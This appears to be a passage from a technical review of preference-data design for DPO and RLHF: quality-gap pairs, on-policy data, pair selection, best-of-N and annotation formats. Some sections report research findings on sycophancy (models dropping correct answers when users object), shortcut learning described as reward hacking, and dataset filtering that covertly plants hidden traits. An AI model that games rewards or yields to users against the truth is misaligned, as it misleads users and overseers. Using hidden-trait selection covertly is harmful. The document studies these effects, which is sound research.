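Studies still disagree about how much it helps to improve chosen responses that are already better than those of the model in training. Geng and colleagues found little benefit, while Pan and colleagues found large gains. Geng and colleagues changed which model wrote the responses, whereas Pan and colleagues used a reward model to pick responses from a mixture. Picking the top response for every prompt also selects for whatever style the reward model scores highly, and the AI judge in AlpacaEval may score the same style highly. Using both methods of raising quality on the same prompts could settle the disagreement,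 but neither group did this.

### The quality-gap recipe in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) applies the recipe on a large scale to an open model. The preference data for the version that reasons at length before answering has 200,000 prompts, with chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. The Tülu 3 recipe was harder to apply here because it needs a varied pool of models, and few open models at the time produced visible reasoning.

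| | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected responses | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B before preference training | 70.3 |
| After fine-tuning on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The model that wrote the chosen responses is far stronger than Olmo 3 7B, so this differs from learning from two weak responses. Imitating the chosen responses still did harm. The developers suggest that these responses were worse than the examples Olmo 3 7B had already learned from, so it had nothing to gain by copying them. The DPO gains came mainly in mathematics and coding, while the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

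The benefit lasted through the next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which brought the model to 74.1 after DPO and to 71.9 after fine-tuning alone, though each figure comes from a single run. For the version that answers without long reasoning, the developers combined quality-gap pairs with pairs labelled by an AI judge and report that the two complemented each other. The preference data for Instella-MoE come from the same two Qwen models.

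Other experiments in 2026 found limits. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked whether the larger model's response really is better on tasks with known answers. In most pairs, both answers were wrong. Where only one was right, it came from the larger model in 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs for agent tasks, but in only about 66% for reasoning tasks. Training the stronger Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B search model's responses over those of its 3B counterpart lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions. The paper suggests that the two search models had trained on tasks of different difficulty and learned different things, so the larger one was not simply a better version of the smaller.

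Correctness may also be a smaller part of the gap than it seems. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes four datasets built from the same 3,500 mathematics problems, covering every combination of right and wrong answers on the chosen and rejected sides. A 4B model wrote all the responses, and an 8B model learned from them. Training on each dataset raised the 8B model's score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. So the gains must come largely from something other than correctness, perhaps how the responses set out their reasoning.

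### On-policy and offline data

The responses in these recipes mostly come from other models, and the developer collects them before training begins. This is *offline data*. In *on-policy data*, the model being trained writes the responses. Developers can collect these responses once, from the starting model, or keep collecting new ones as the model changes.

The main argument for on-policy data is that it covers the kinds of responses the model actually produces. Suppose the model often invents an illness when it drafts an excuse for a late assignment, but the models that wrote the training pairs never do. Then no pair penalises the invention, and the model may keep doing it after training. If the responses came from the model itself, some would include an invented illness, and an annotator could reject them.

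Pan and colleagues state a theorem that a step of DPO leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response never appears in the sampled pairs. They calculate how the loss changes with each response's log-ratio separately, as if training could adjust one response without affecting any other. In a real network, responses share parameters, which is how "Yes" gained probability in Razin and colleagues' experiment without appearing in the pair. Probabilities also have to sum to one, so a missing response's probability changes whenever the total for all other responses changes. The theorem shows which responses the data give no direct guidance about, but the probabilities of those responses can still change.

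*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO and similar offline methods need data covering the whole range of possible responses to guarantee reaching the best policy. Reinforcement learning needs coverage only near the reference model, because it keeps sampling from the policy and can penalise it for drifting from that model. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments that sampling from the policy and lowering the probability of bad responses both worked better than imitating good ones. On-policy sampling helped most when the starting model rarely wrote the best responses.

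More recent evidence suggests that a small share of responses from the model being trained can be enough. For 10% or 20% of their prompts, Pan and colleagues had the starting model write eight responses and put the one with the highest reward score into the pair. When the chosen responses were of high quality, doing this for 10% of prompts raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% and the GSM8K score from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 58.6 to 56.7. Doing it for 20% of prompts gave no better results.

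With lower-quality chosen responses, the reported gain on AlpacaEval was only 1.9 points, from 25.8% to 27.7%. That may be too high, because the 25.8% baseline appears to come from a lower tier of chosen responses. Compared with the matching tier, which scored 26.7%, the gain would be 1.0 point.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data. The main text describes the new responses as rejected ones, but the procedure in the appendix makes a new response the chosen one whenever it outscores the old one. Some of the improvement could therefore come from higher-scoring chosen responses.

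On-policy pairs have a drawback too, because they can cause the kind of displacement that Razin and colleagues found with pairs of refusals. One compromise is to mix sources. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the Tülu 3 pool contains responses from the model in training and from other models.

### When the source gives the answer away

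If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, training can succeed by learning to tell the two models apart. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a superficial feature reveals. Suppose the chosen model uses the feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$. Someone who guesses which response was chosen from this feature alone will be right with probability

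$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, guessing which model wrote a response from its use of bullet points is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't weaken this pattern, because the same two models produce every pair. If beta is 0.1 and the use of bullet points is unrelated to everything else in the responses, the ratio formula multiplies the odds of a bulleted response by about five billion.

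The pattern should weaken when the responses come from many models and a judge labels them, because a model that often uses bullet points will win some comparisons and lose others. This works only if the judge ignores bullet points and the better models don't also use more of them.

Curci and colleagues tested the single-pair recipe on six small models, using prompts from a preference dataset made for OLMo 2. The original dataset, with responses from several models and labels from an AI judge, improved all six on average. New pairs, in which Qwen3-4B's response was marked as preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's, made half of the models worse and helped the others little or not at all. They also trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the dataset was designed for. The original data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while datasets from single pairs of models lowered it by an average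 of 0.14 points.

This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results, including their success with OLMo-2-7B. Curci and colleagues mostly trained smaller models and used different pairs of source models, but they don't show which difference matters.

The source of a response was easy to recognise. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. Length can't be the whole explanation, because pairs from two OLMo 2 models had almost no length difference and still gave poor results. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, separated chosen from rejected responses with a score of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where 50% is chance.

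These classifiers show that a shortcut was available, but not that the trained models used it. Curci and colleagues report that models trained on single-pair data ranked the training pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often but did no better on benchmarks. They interpret this as reward hacking. But the responses differed in quality between the two datasets, and a larger real difference in quality within a pair would also make it easier to rank.

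Their best evidence comes from a test that added source models but no judge. They divided nine models into three tiers by benchmark performance and always chose the response from the higher-tier model.

| Model trained | Average gain, single pairs | Average gain, nine source models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 | 0.06 |

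The larger pool improved three of the four models, but all four still performed much worse than with the judged data. Variety seems to explain part of this gap, and the judge may well explain much of the rest.

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that training on responses from several models improved general abilities but left the trained model easier to trick into answering harmful requests. The safety results were worst when a stronger model wrote the chosen responses and the model in training wrote the rejected ones. Using only the model's own responses was safer. The paper too found that chosen and rejected responses from different models were easy to separate by superficial cues. Drawing on a large pool of models doesn't remove those cues if the strongest models still write most of the chosen responses. When one model writes both responses in a pair, differences between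 models can't reveal which one was chosen.

Differences between source models can also pass on behaviour that no single pair displays. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* reports how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for example by asking "Are you sure?". Each model faced objections on 1,000 multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly. Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Training only on the quality-gap pairs brought the rate to 35%, and training on the same pairs with the order reversed brought it down to 0.6%.

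The pairs themselves don't appear to reward giving in to users. Only 11 conversations in the dataset involve a user correcting a fact, and in those the user is usually right. An AI judge found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. But when tested directly, Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 datasets from different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. Larger models tend to give in more often, so this correlation may partly reflect other differences between large and small models.

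Removing the 60,000 pairs most closely associated with the behaviour didn't reduce it, and a random sample of about 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect. Because the trait is spread thinly across the data, the paper recommends changing where the responses come from. Developers can choose source models that give in about equally often, or have a judge select responses from a large pool. Training on the judged half of the Olmo 3 data produced less than half of the original increase.

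## Which pairs are compared, and how often

A pool of 16 responses to one prompt contains 120 possible pairs, and a developer can usually afford to label only a few of them. If the judge fits the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can give every response any probability, the choice of pairs doesn't affect the ideal result. Real language models can't give every response any probability. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, under this limitation, how often each pair is compared can determine whether DPO improves a model or makes it worse, even with unlimited labels from a judge who fits Bradley-Terry exactly.

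### When the policy can't express the reward

DPO uses $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as a response's score, so a policy with limited flexibility can produce only some sets of scores. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, among these sets, DPO picks the one whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, with more weight on pairs compared more often in the data. The same weighted compromise occurs when a judge's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Here the preferences do fit the model, but the policy can't produce the scores that match them, a case of *misspecification*.

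In one example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where each response is equally likely and the mean reward is 1. Lowering $\theta$ moves probability from A to B, the best response, so training should lower it.

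The judge prefers A to C 73% of the time, and this policy can rank A above C only by raising $\theta$, which makes B less likely. The other two comparisons favour lowering $\theta$, so the result depends on how often each pair is compared.

| Comparisons of A–B, B–C and A–C | $\theta$ after DPO | Policy for A, B, C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
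| 10, 10 and 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |

With the uneven counts, the best response becomes the least likely one. Multiplying all three counts by a thousand would not change this, because only their proportions matter. Under this loss, training goes the wrong way once the data contain more than about 3.6 times as many comparisons of A with C as of each other pair. Drawing both responses from this starting policy would produce equal counts, so the failure occurs only if someone selects the pairs or draws them from a more lopsided source, and real reference models are very lopsided.

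Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem if its reward model is accurate. A reward model that can represent the rewards 1, 2 and 0 will recover them from either set of counts, up to a constant. Reinforcement learning then weights each response by how often the policy produces it, so the counts no longer matter. The mean reward can't fall, because the starting policy has no penalty for distance from the reference model, and a policy with a penalty needs at least that much extra reward to score higher on the RLHF objective. With beta at 1, which reproduces the published figures, this one-parameter policy maximizes the objective at response probabilities of about 0.09, 0.66 and 0.25, with a mean reward of 1.42.

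But if the reward model can't represent the true rewards either, its fit also depends on the counts, and the misspecification has only moved from the policy to the reward model. The general comparison by Gopalan and colleagues also assumes a beta large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, but developers commonly use small values.

They propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, which gives each response in the training data an adjustable offset to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. After training with AuxDPO on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. It's less clear that the offsets work as the theory describes, because they must satisfy one equation for every parameter of the model. With billions of parameters and a few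 hundred thousand pairs, the only exact solution is usually all zeros. The implementation therefore enforces the equations loosely, one batch at a time, and pushes the offsets away from zero.

### Margin and connectivity

The choice of pairs also matters when a developer has few labels, even if the model can represent the judge's scores. In their earlier theoretical paper, Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties of a dataset that determine how accurately a reward model learns to rank responses.

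One is the *margin*, the difference between two responses' true scores. A model ranks a pair correctly as long as its error about the difference is smaller than the difference itself, so wide margins tolerate large errors. The other is *connectivity*, which measures how well the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter in use. Take any two scoring functions $f$ and $g$ that the model could learn, and write $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ for the score differences they assign to a pair. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

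$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

If connectivity is close to zero, two functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs but disagree on the test pairs, and which one is right can't be determined from the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove an error bound that is inversely proportional to connectivity.

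In synthetic tests, choosing rejected responses to raise connectivity improved accuracy only where margins were already wide. The researchers also measured connectivity and margins on real data. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four models on UltraFeedback comparisons.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
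|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (preferences inferred from Reddit votes) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest margins but higher accuracy than both safety-related datasets, which fits the claim that connectivity matters. However, connectivity and accuracy match only loosely. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of resembling the test.

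### Best-of-N pairs

Developers often build a preference pair by generating $N$ responses to a prompt and having a judge pick the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a reward model learns from such pairs and how large $N$ should be.

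The mathematics is simplest if the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same source. The chosen and rejected responses are then independent, so a response's score is the logarithm of its probability of being chosen divided by its probability of being rejected. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the source's responses that are no better than $y$. If no single response is very common, $y$ beats the other $N-1$ candidates with probability of about $F(y)^{N-1}$, and the score is

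$$r(y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

The reward model recovers the judge's ranking but not the scores. The reward gap between a 90th-percentile response and the median response is the same whether the judge scored the first slightly higher or much higher.

Raising $N$ widens every margin but makes comparisons between mediocre responses rare. When both responses come from the same batch of candidates, they can both fall in the bottom half only if all $N$ candidates do.

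| $N$ | Margin of the 90th percentile over the median | Implied win rate | Same-batch pairs entirely from the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% | 6% |
| 16 | 8.82 | 99.99% | 0.002% |

As the number of candidates $N$ grows, nearly every record compares one of the very best responses with something else. If the developer always rejects the worst candidate, the data approach a single comparison of the best response with the worst. Margins grow in proportion to $N$, while Pukdee and colleagues' connectivity bounds contain terms that shrink exponentially.

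For DPO, a larger $N$ has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$. If the rejected responses come from the reference model, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $F(y)^{(N-1)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, this is equivalent to best-of-$N$ sampling. With $N = 4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 30, so the ideal policy is equivalent to best-of-31 sampling.

In practice the rejected response comes from the same batch, so if the judge reliably finds the best candidate, the chosen response is always the better of the pair. No finite scores fit such data perfectly, so the result depends on the limits of the reward model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this result approaches the one for independent draws as $N$ grows. This makes sense because independent draws produce fewer reversed pairs as $N$ grows. A freshly drawn response would outrank the best of 4 in one pair out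 of five, but the best of 16 in only one out of 17.

They use this trade-off to derive a rule for choosing $N$, which should be large when labels are scarce and small when labels are easy to get and generating responses is the main constraint. On synthetic data, larger values were more accurate with few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, $N = 2$ was up to 10% more accurate than $N = 8$. They also tested the rule on UltraFeedback prompts, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the responses and another reward model judging them. There, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$, though the latter needed half as many generated responses. Unlike on the synthetic data, a small $N$ was never more accurate than a large one in this test.

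Whether a large $N$ saves labelling depends on whether labels are counted as finished pairs or as individual comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues write that a knockout tournament finds the best of $N$ responses in at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but $\log_2 N$ is the number of rounds. A knockout among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ would require 30,720 judgements, compared with 8,192 for the pairs with $N = 2$. A large $N$ does save labelling when annotators can pick the best of many candidates at a glance, as they might with images, but this is doubtful for long answers that they have to read two at a time.

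The second rule is to generate many candidates in the quality range where distinctions matter, because the margin between two responses grows with the share of candidates whose quality lies between them. For safety, these are mediocre responses that fall between harmful and acceptable ones. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by resampling candidates from different quality bands, with $N = 4$. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it, as predicted.

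The results on school mathematics problems are harder to interpret. The rule recommends many near-correct solutions, yet accuracy rose when the researchers removed responses from the middle of the range. They explain that the candidates were already strong, so the boundary between wrong and right answers was not in the middle. That may be true, but a rule that depends on knowing where this boundary lies is difficult to apply in advance. All of these tests also measure only the reward model's accuracy, without training a policy on it.

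### Choosing pairs under a labelling budget

Best-of-$N$ sampling applies one procedure to every prompt. A developer could instead generate a large pool of responses and identify the most informative pairs before sending any to annotators. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma derive a criterion for choosing pairs from the quality of the policy that DPO would produce.

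Represent each response by a vector of features $\phi(y)$, such as the model's internal representation of it, and suppose the policy's log-probabilities are linear in those features. A comparison between $y$ and $y'$ is informative about the direction in which their features differ, $g = \beta(\phi(y) - \phi(y'))$. Averaging $g g^\top$ over the pairs in a plan $D$ gives the matrix $\Sigma_D$, which is large in directions that the plan measures well. A second matrix, $I$, describes how much the features vary among the responses that the ideal policy would write. The criterion is to minimise

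$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

where the dagger denotes an inverse restricted to the directions that comparisons can measure. Apart from constants, this is the average uncertainty about the difference in score between two responses drawn from the ideal policy. Uncertainty about responses that this policy would almost never write costs little.

Suppose responses differ only in length and accuracy, and both matter equally, so $I$ is the identity matrix. A plan whose pairs differ mostly in length might have 0.9 and 0.1 on the diagonal of $\Sigma_D$, which gives a trace of 1/0.9 + 1/0.1, or 11.1. A plan that covers both equally, with 0.5 and 0.5, gives a trace of 4.

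Han and colleagues prove that with enough labels, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is, with high probability, at most a constant times this trace divided by the number of labels, $n$. In the example, the balanced plan would therefore need about 36% as many labels for the same guarantee. They also prove that if the true parameters come from a known prior distribution, the average shortfall of any estimation method is at least $\beta/(2n)$ times the average trace. The trace depends on the ideal policy, which nobody knows before labelling, so they calculate the trace from the reference model instead. They show that this substitution makes little difference if the two policies are close.

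In synthetic tests with 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, their plan's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier experimental design method, and 58% to 61% smaller than that of a single-batch version of ActiveDPO. In separate tests, sampling pairs in proportion to the reference model's probabilities did badly because it kept comparing the responses the model already wrote most often.

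Han and colleagues then tested the criterion on language models. For the first test, they fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one version, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose 175 of the 1,000 pairs. In the other, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. In both versions, the selected pairs gave a higher reward than pairs taken in the order they came, at the same distance from the reference model. These results are averages over 30 runs of the first version and 80 of the second.

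The second test used the Anthropic-HH dataset of 160,800 preference pairs and Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The selected pairs produced a higher win rate at all three sampling temperatures with budgets of 80,400 and 96,480 pairs (50% and 60% of the pool). GPT-4.1 judged the responses to 500 test prompts at each temperature.

This is weaker evidence that the method saves labels. Annotators had already labelled every pair in the pool, and the starting model had been trained on the chosen response from each pair, including pairs outside the budget. The baseline also used the first pairs in the pool instead of a random sample, so any ordering in the file could have put it at a disadvantage.

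The theory also assumes that the policy class contains the ideal policy, which Gopalan and colleagues deny. An informative plan compares some pairs more often than others. This is harmless if the policy can represent the true rewards. Otherwise, the plan also determines which errors remain after DPO training, and a criterion based only on uncertainty does not account for this.

### Choosing pairs as labels arrive

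Han and colleagues choose all the pairs in advance, which suits human annotation in large batches. Active selection uses the labels collected so far to choose the next pair. Most active methods select the pairs whose score difference is most uncertain, but Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels. Suppose the estimated score differences are 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the winner is already clear. The second range includes zero, so that pair's winner is still unknown.

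Their greedy algorithm therefore asks about the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. They prove that the saving can be large. Take 100 pairs that reveal nothing about one another, 99 with a score difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that evens out the uncertainty needs about 100/0.1², or 10,000 labels, to get every winner right. The greedy algorithm needs about 100 + 1/0.1², or 200.

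Zhao and Jun's result is compatible with the advice to seek wide margins when labels are scarce, because the two concern different situations. Raising $N$ in best-of-$N$ sampling widens margins by changing the win rates in the data, while Zhao and Jun take the judge's win rates as fixed and ask how to divide labels among the pairs. They also require the reward model to rank every pair correctly, which is demanding because near-ties take the most labels to resolve. A policy loses little by preferring the slightly worse response in a near-tie, so Han and colleagues' criterion suits policy training better.

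Active selection has helped more in some experiments than in others. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by its two methods did better on benchmarks than models trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the original UltraFeedback procedure, or by older active methods. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection. The methods reduce the number of labels needed, but they still have to generate many responses to choose from.

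*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds that it is hard to improve on random selection of pairs in online DPO. In this setup, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and an AI judge labels the pairs selected from them. The experiments vary only the selection method and the model that guides it, keeping the prompts, starting model and labelling budget fixed. The result may be because responses from a single policy are similar, so a selection method has little to choose between.

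### Selecting pairs after they have labels

Developers also filter preference data after annotators have labelled it. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali et al., 2026) shows that this filtering can give a model a trait that appears in none of the pairs. Depending on which subset of an ordinary preference dataset they were trained on, models showed particular likes, took on a different persona, or answered in a language that the dataset didn't contain.

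Their method, logit-linear selection, uses a teacher model and a system prompt $s$ that describes the trait, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. Each pair gets the score

$$w = \log\frac{p(y_c \mid x, s)}{p(y_r \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y_c \mid x)}{p(y_r \mid x)}$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability of writing a response. The score is positive if the system prompt makes the teacher favour the chosen response over the rejected one more than it otherwise would. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains another model on them with DPO, without the system prompt. The trained model then behaves as if it had received the prompt.

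An instruction to answer in Spanish can slightly shift the teacher's preference between two responses, even when both are in English and about gardening. The shift in a single pair carries almost no information about Spanish, but thousands of shifts in the same direction can add up to a strong signal.

The theory of DPO helps explain why the method works. Apart from the factor beta, $w$ is the quantity inside the DPO loss when the policy is the teacher with the system prompt and the reference model is the teacher without it. The pairs with high $w$ are therefore those whose recorded order best fits the prompted teacher. Selecting them gives a subset that resembles data built to turn the unprompted teacher into the prompted one.

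This kind of selection differs from choosing which pairs to label, because $w$ depends on which response won. Suppose annotators are evenly split between two responses. If a filter keeps only the records in which the first one won, its win rate in the data rises from 50% to 100%, although every remaining label is genuine. A filter that depends on the winner changes the win rates, as does replacing the source of a constructed pair. Han and colleagues' criterion doesn't do this, because $g g^\top$ is the same whichever response comes first. Keeping only the pairs on which a reward model agrees with the annotators is riskier, because that filter does depend on the winner.

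The effect carries over between models with different architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected subsets with OLMo-2-1B-Instruct as the teacher, then trained that model and four unrelated ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Models trained on the selected subsets showed the intended trait more strongly than both the original models and models trained on random subsets. The paper also introduces SALVE, a method for recovering prompts that describe the hidden trait. Developers can use it to search for traits that reading the pairs one by one would not reveal.

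## What annotators are asked and what they can see

Two developers can send the same pairs to the same annotators and get different labels. One might ask which reply to the professor is better, while the other asks annotators to score each reply out of seven. One might also show them the course's rules on late work, or ask only after the professor has answered.

### What each format records

| Format | What it records | What it discards |
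|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Which of two responses is better | How much better it is, and whether the annotator saw any difference |
| Choice with a tie option | Also when the annotator sees no difference | How much better the winner is |
| Choice with stated strength | Also whether the preference is slight or clear | Finer differences in strength |
| Separate ratings | A level for each response | Differences smaller than one step of the scale |
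| Best of several | The winner | The order of the rest |
| Full ranking | The order of several responses | The size of the gaps between them |

The Bradley-Terry loss needs only a winner and a loser, so developers often reduce the richer formats to binary choices before training.

Binary choices show how strongly an annotator prefers one reply to another only if the annotator sometimes chooses the other. Suppose one annotator values a polite reply at 1, a joking one at 0.9 and a curt one at 0, while another values them at 1, 0.1 and 0. If both always choose the reply they value more, their labels will be identical on every pair, even if a developer repeats the questions many times. If they instead chose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, with these values as scores, the first would choose the polite reply over the joking one 52% of the time and the second 71%. Even then, a developer who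 collects one label per pair from each annotator would see only a single choice, not these rates.

The missing information matters when a model has to decide whether to take a risk. Suppose it can give a safe answer as good as the joking reply, or a risky one that is equally likely to be as good as the polite reply or as bad as the curt one. The risky answer is worth 0.5 on average to both annotators. The first would prefer the safe answer, which is worth 0.9 to them, and the second would prefer the risky one, because the safe answer is worth only 0.1 to them.

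### Ratings against comparisons

Ratings record how good each response is judged to be, but they don't always give the same order as direct comparisons. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same responses. They had Alpaca-7B, an early open model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. Human annotators did the same for a smaller set. The researchers then ranked the responses by rating, so that a 5 beats a 4, and checked that order against the comparisons.

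| | Human annotators (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (about 42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report a disagreement rate of about 60% between the two formats, but most of the disagreements are pairs that tie in one format and have a winner in the other. Ties were likely because about 80% of responses got a rating above 4. When a pair had a winner in both formats, human annotators chose the same winner about two-thirds of the time.

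To measure how far people agree on comparisons, the researchers checked a fourth annotator against the majority of three others, counting a tie on one side as half an agreement. Agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, agreement between the human labels from the two formats was 63.1%, so changing the format altered the labels about as much as changing the annotator did. If different people filled in the two forms, ordinary disagreement could explain much of the mismatch between formats. It can't explain the mismatch for GPT-3.5, which produced both sets of its labels.

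The pairs with conflicting results tended to contain responses of similar quality, where a small shift in attention can decide the outcome. In one case, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while annotators who rated them separately marked it down for its density.

To test whether the feedback format affects a trained model, Bansal and colleagues fitted one reward model to GPT-3.5's ratings and another to its comparisons. In their main experiment, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses to each of 553 test instructions, and each reward model selected one response per instruction; they did not train a policy. When human judges compared the selected responses with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, random selection won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model 39.2% and the comparison model 45.1%. When the judges rated responses separately, the ratings model gained 5.0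 points over random selection and the comparison model 4.3. The comparison model's clear lead disappeared, so a developer who uses the same format for training and evaluation may overestimate how much that format helps.

Ratings cost less than comparisons because five responses need five ratings but ten pairwise comparisons. GPT-3.5's ratings cost $150 and its comparisons $600, partly because it judged each pair in both orders. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, first tried separate ratings and found that AI judges often gave similar responses identical scores, though they don't report how often. They settled on a mixed format in which the judge sees two responses together but scores each on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. The response with the higher average score becomes the chosen one.

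### What to do with ties

Bansal and colleagues found that 31% of the human comparisons and 47% of GPT-3.5's were ties. They dropped the ties before fitting the reward model, which is common because the loss requires a winner. But a tie is evidence that two responses are close in quality, and dropping ties makes preferences look stronger than they are.

Suppose annotators compare the polite and joking replies 100 times. The polite reply wins 30 comparisons, the joking reply wins 10, and 60 are ties. Without the ties, the polite reply wins 75% of the time, which implies a score difference of 1.1. If each tie counts as half a win for each reply, the polite reply wins 60% of the time, and the difference is 0.41. With beta at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the polite reply by about 59,000 in the first case and about 58 in the second.

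Counting a tie as half a win for each reply is fair if annotators mean that the replies are equally good. If they mean that they couldn't judge, a developer learns little about quality from the tie, so it would help to offer "equally good" and "can't judge" as separate options. A tie can have a different meaning when the judge is an AI. Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5's preference flipped after they swapped the order of the responses.

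### Strength inferred from other signals

A developer can ask annotators how strong each preference is or try to infer it from their behaviour. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, propose a training method that works with either kind of signal. It needs only a rough ordering of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. Let $s_1$ be the score difference between winner and loser in one comparison, and $s_2$ the difference in another where the preference seems weaker. Training maximises

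$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with no difference in score. The product is large when both winners outscore their losers and the first does so by a wider margin. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

The researchers tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators labelled each pair and said whether their preference was slight or clear. They trained only reward models on this data and measured accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, averaging over 30 runs.

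- Agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over the standard Bradley-Terry loss.
- Stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.
- Response time, on the theory that people answer faster when their preference is strong, didn't help.

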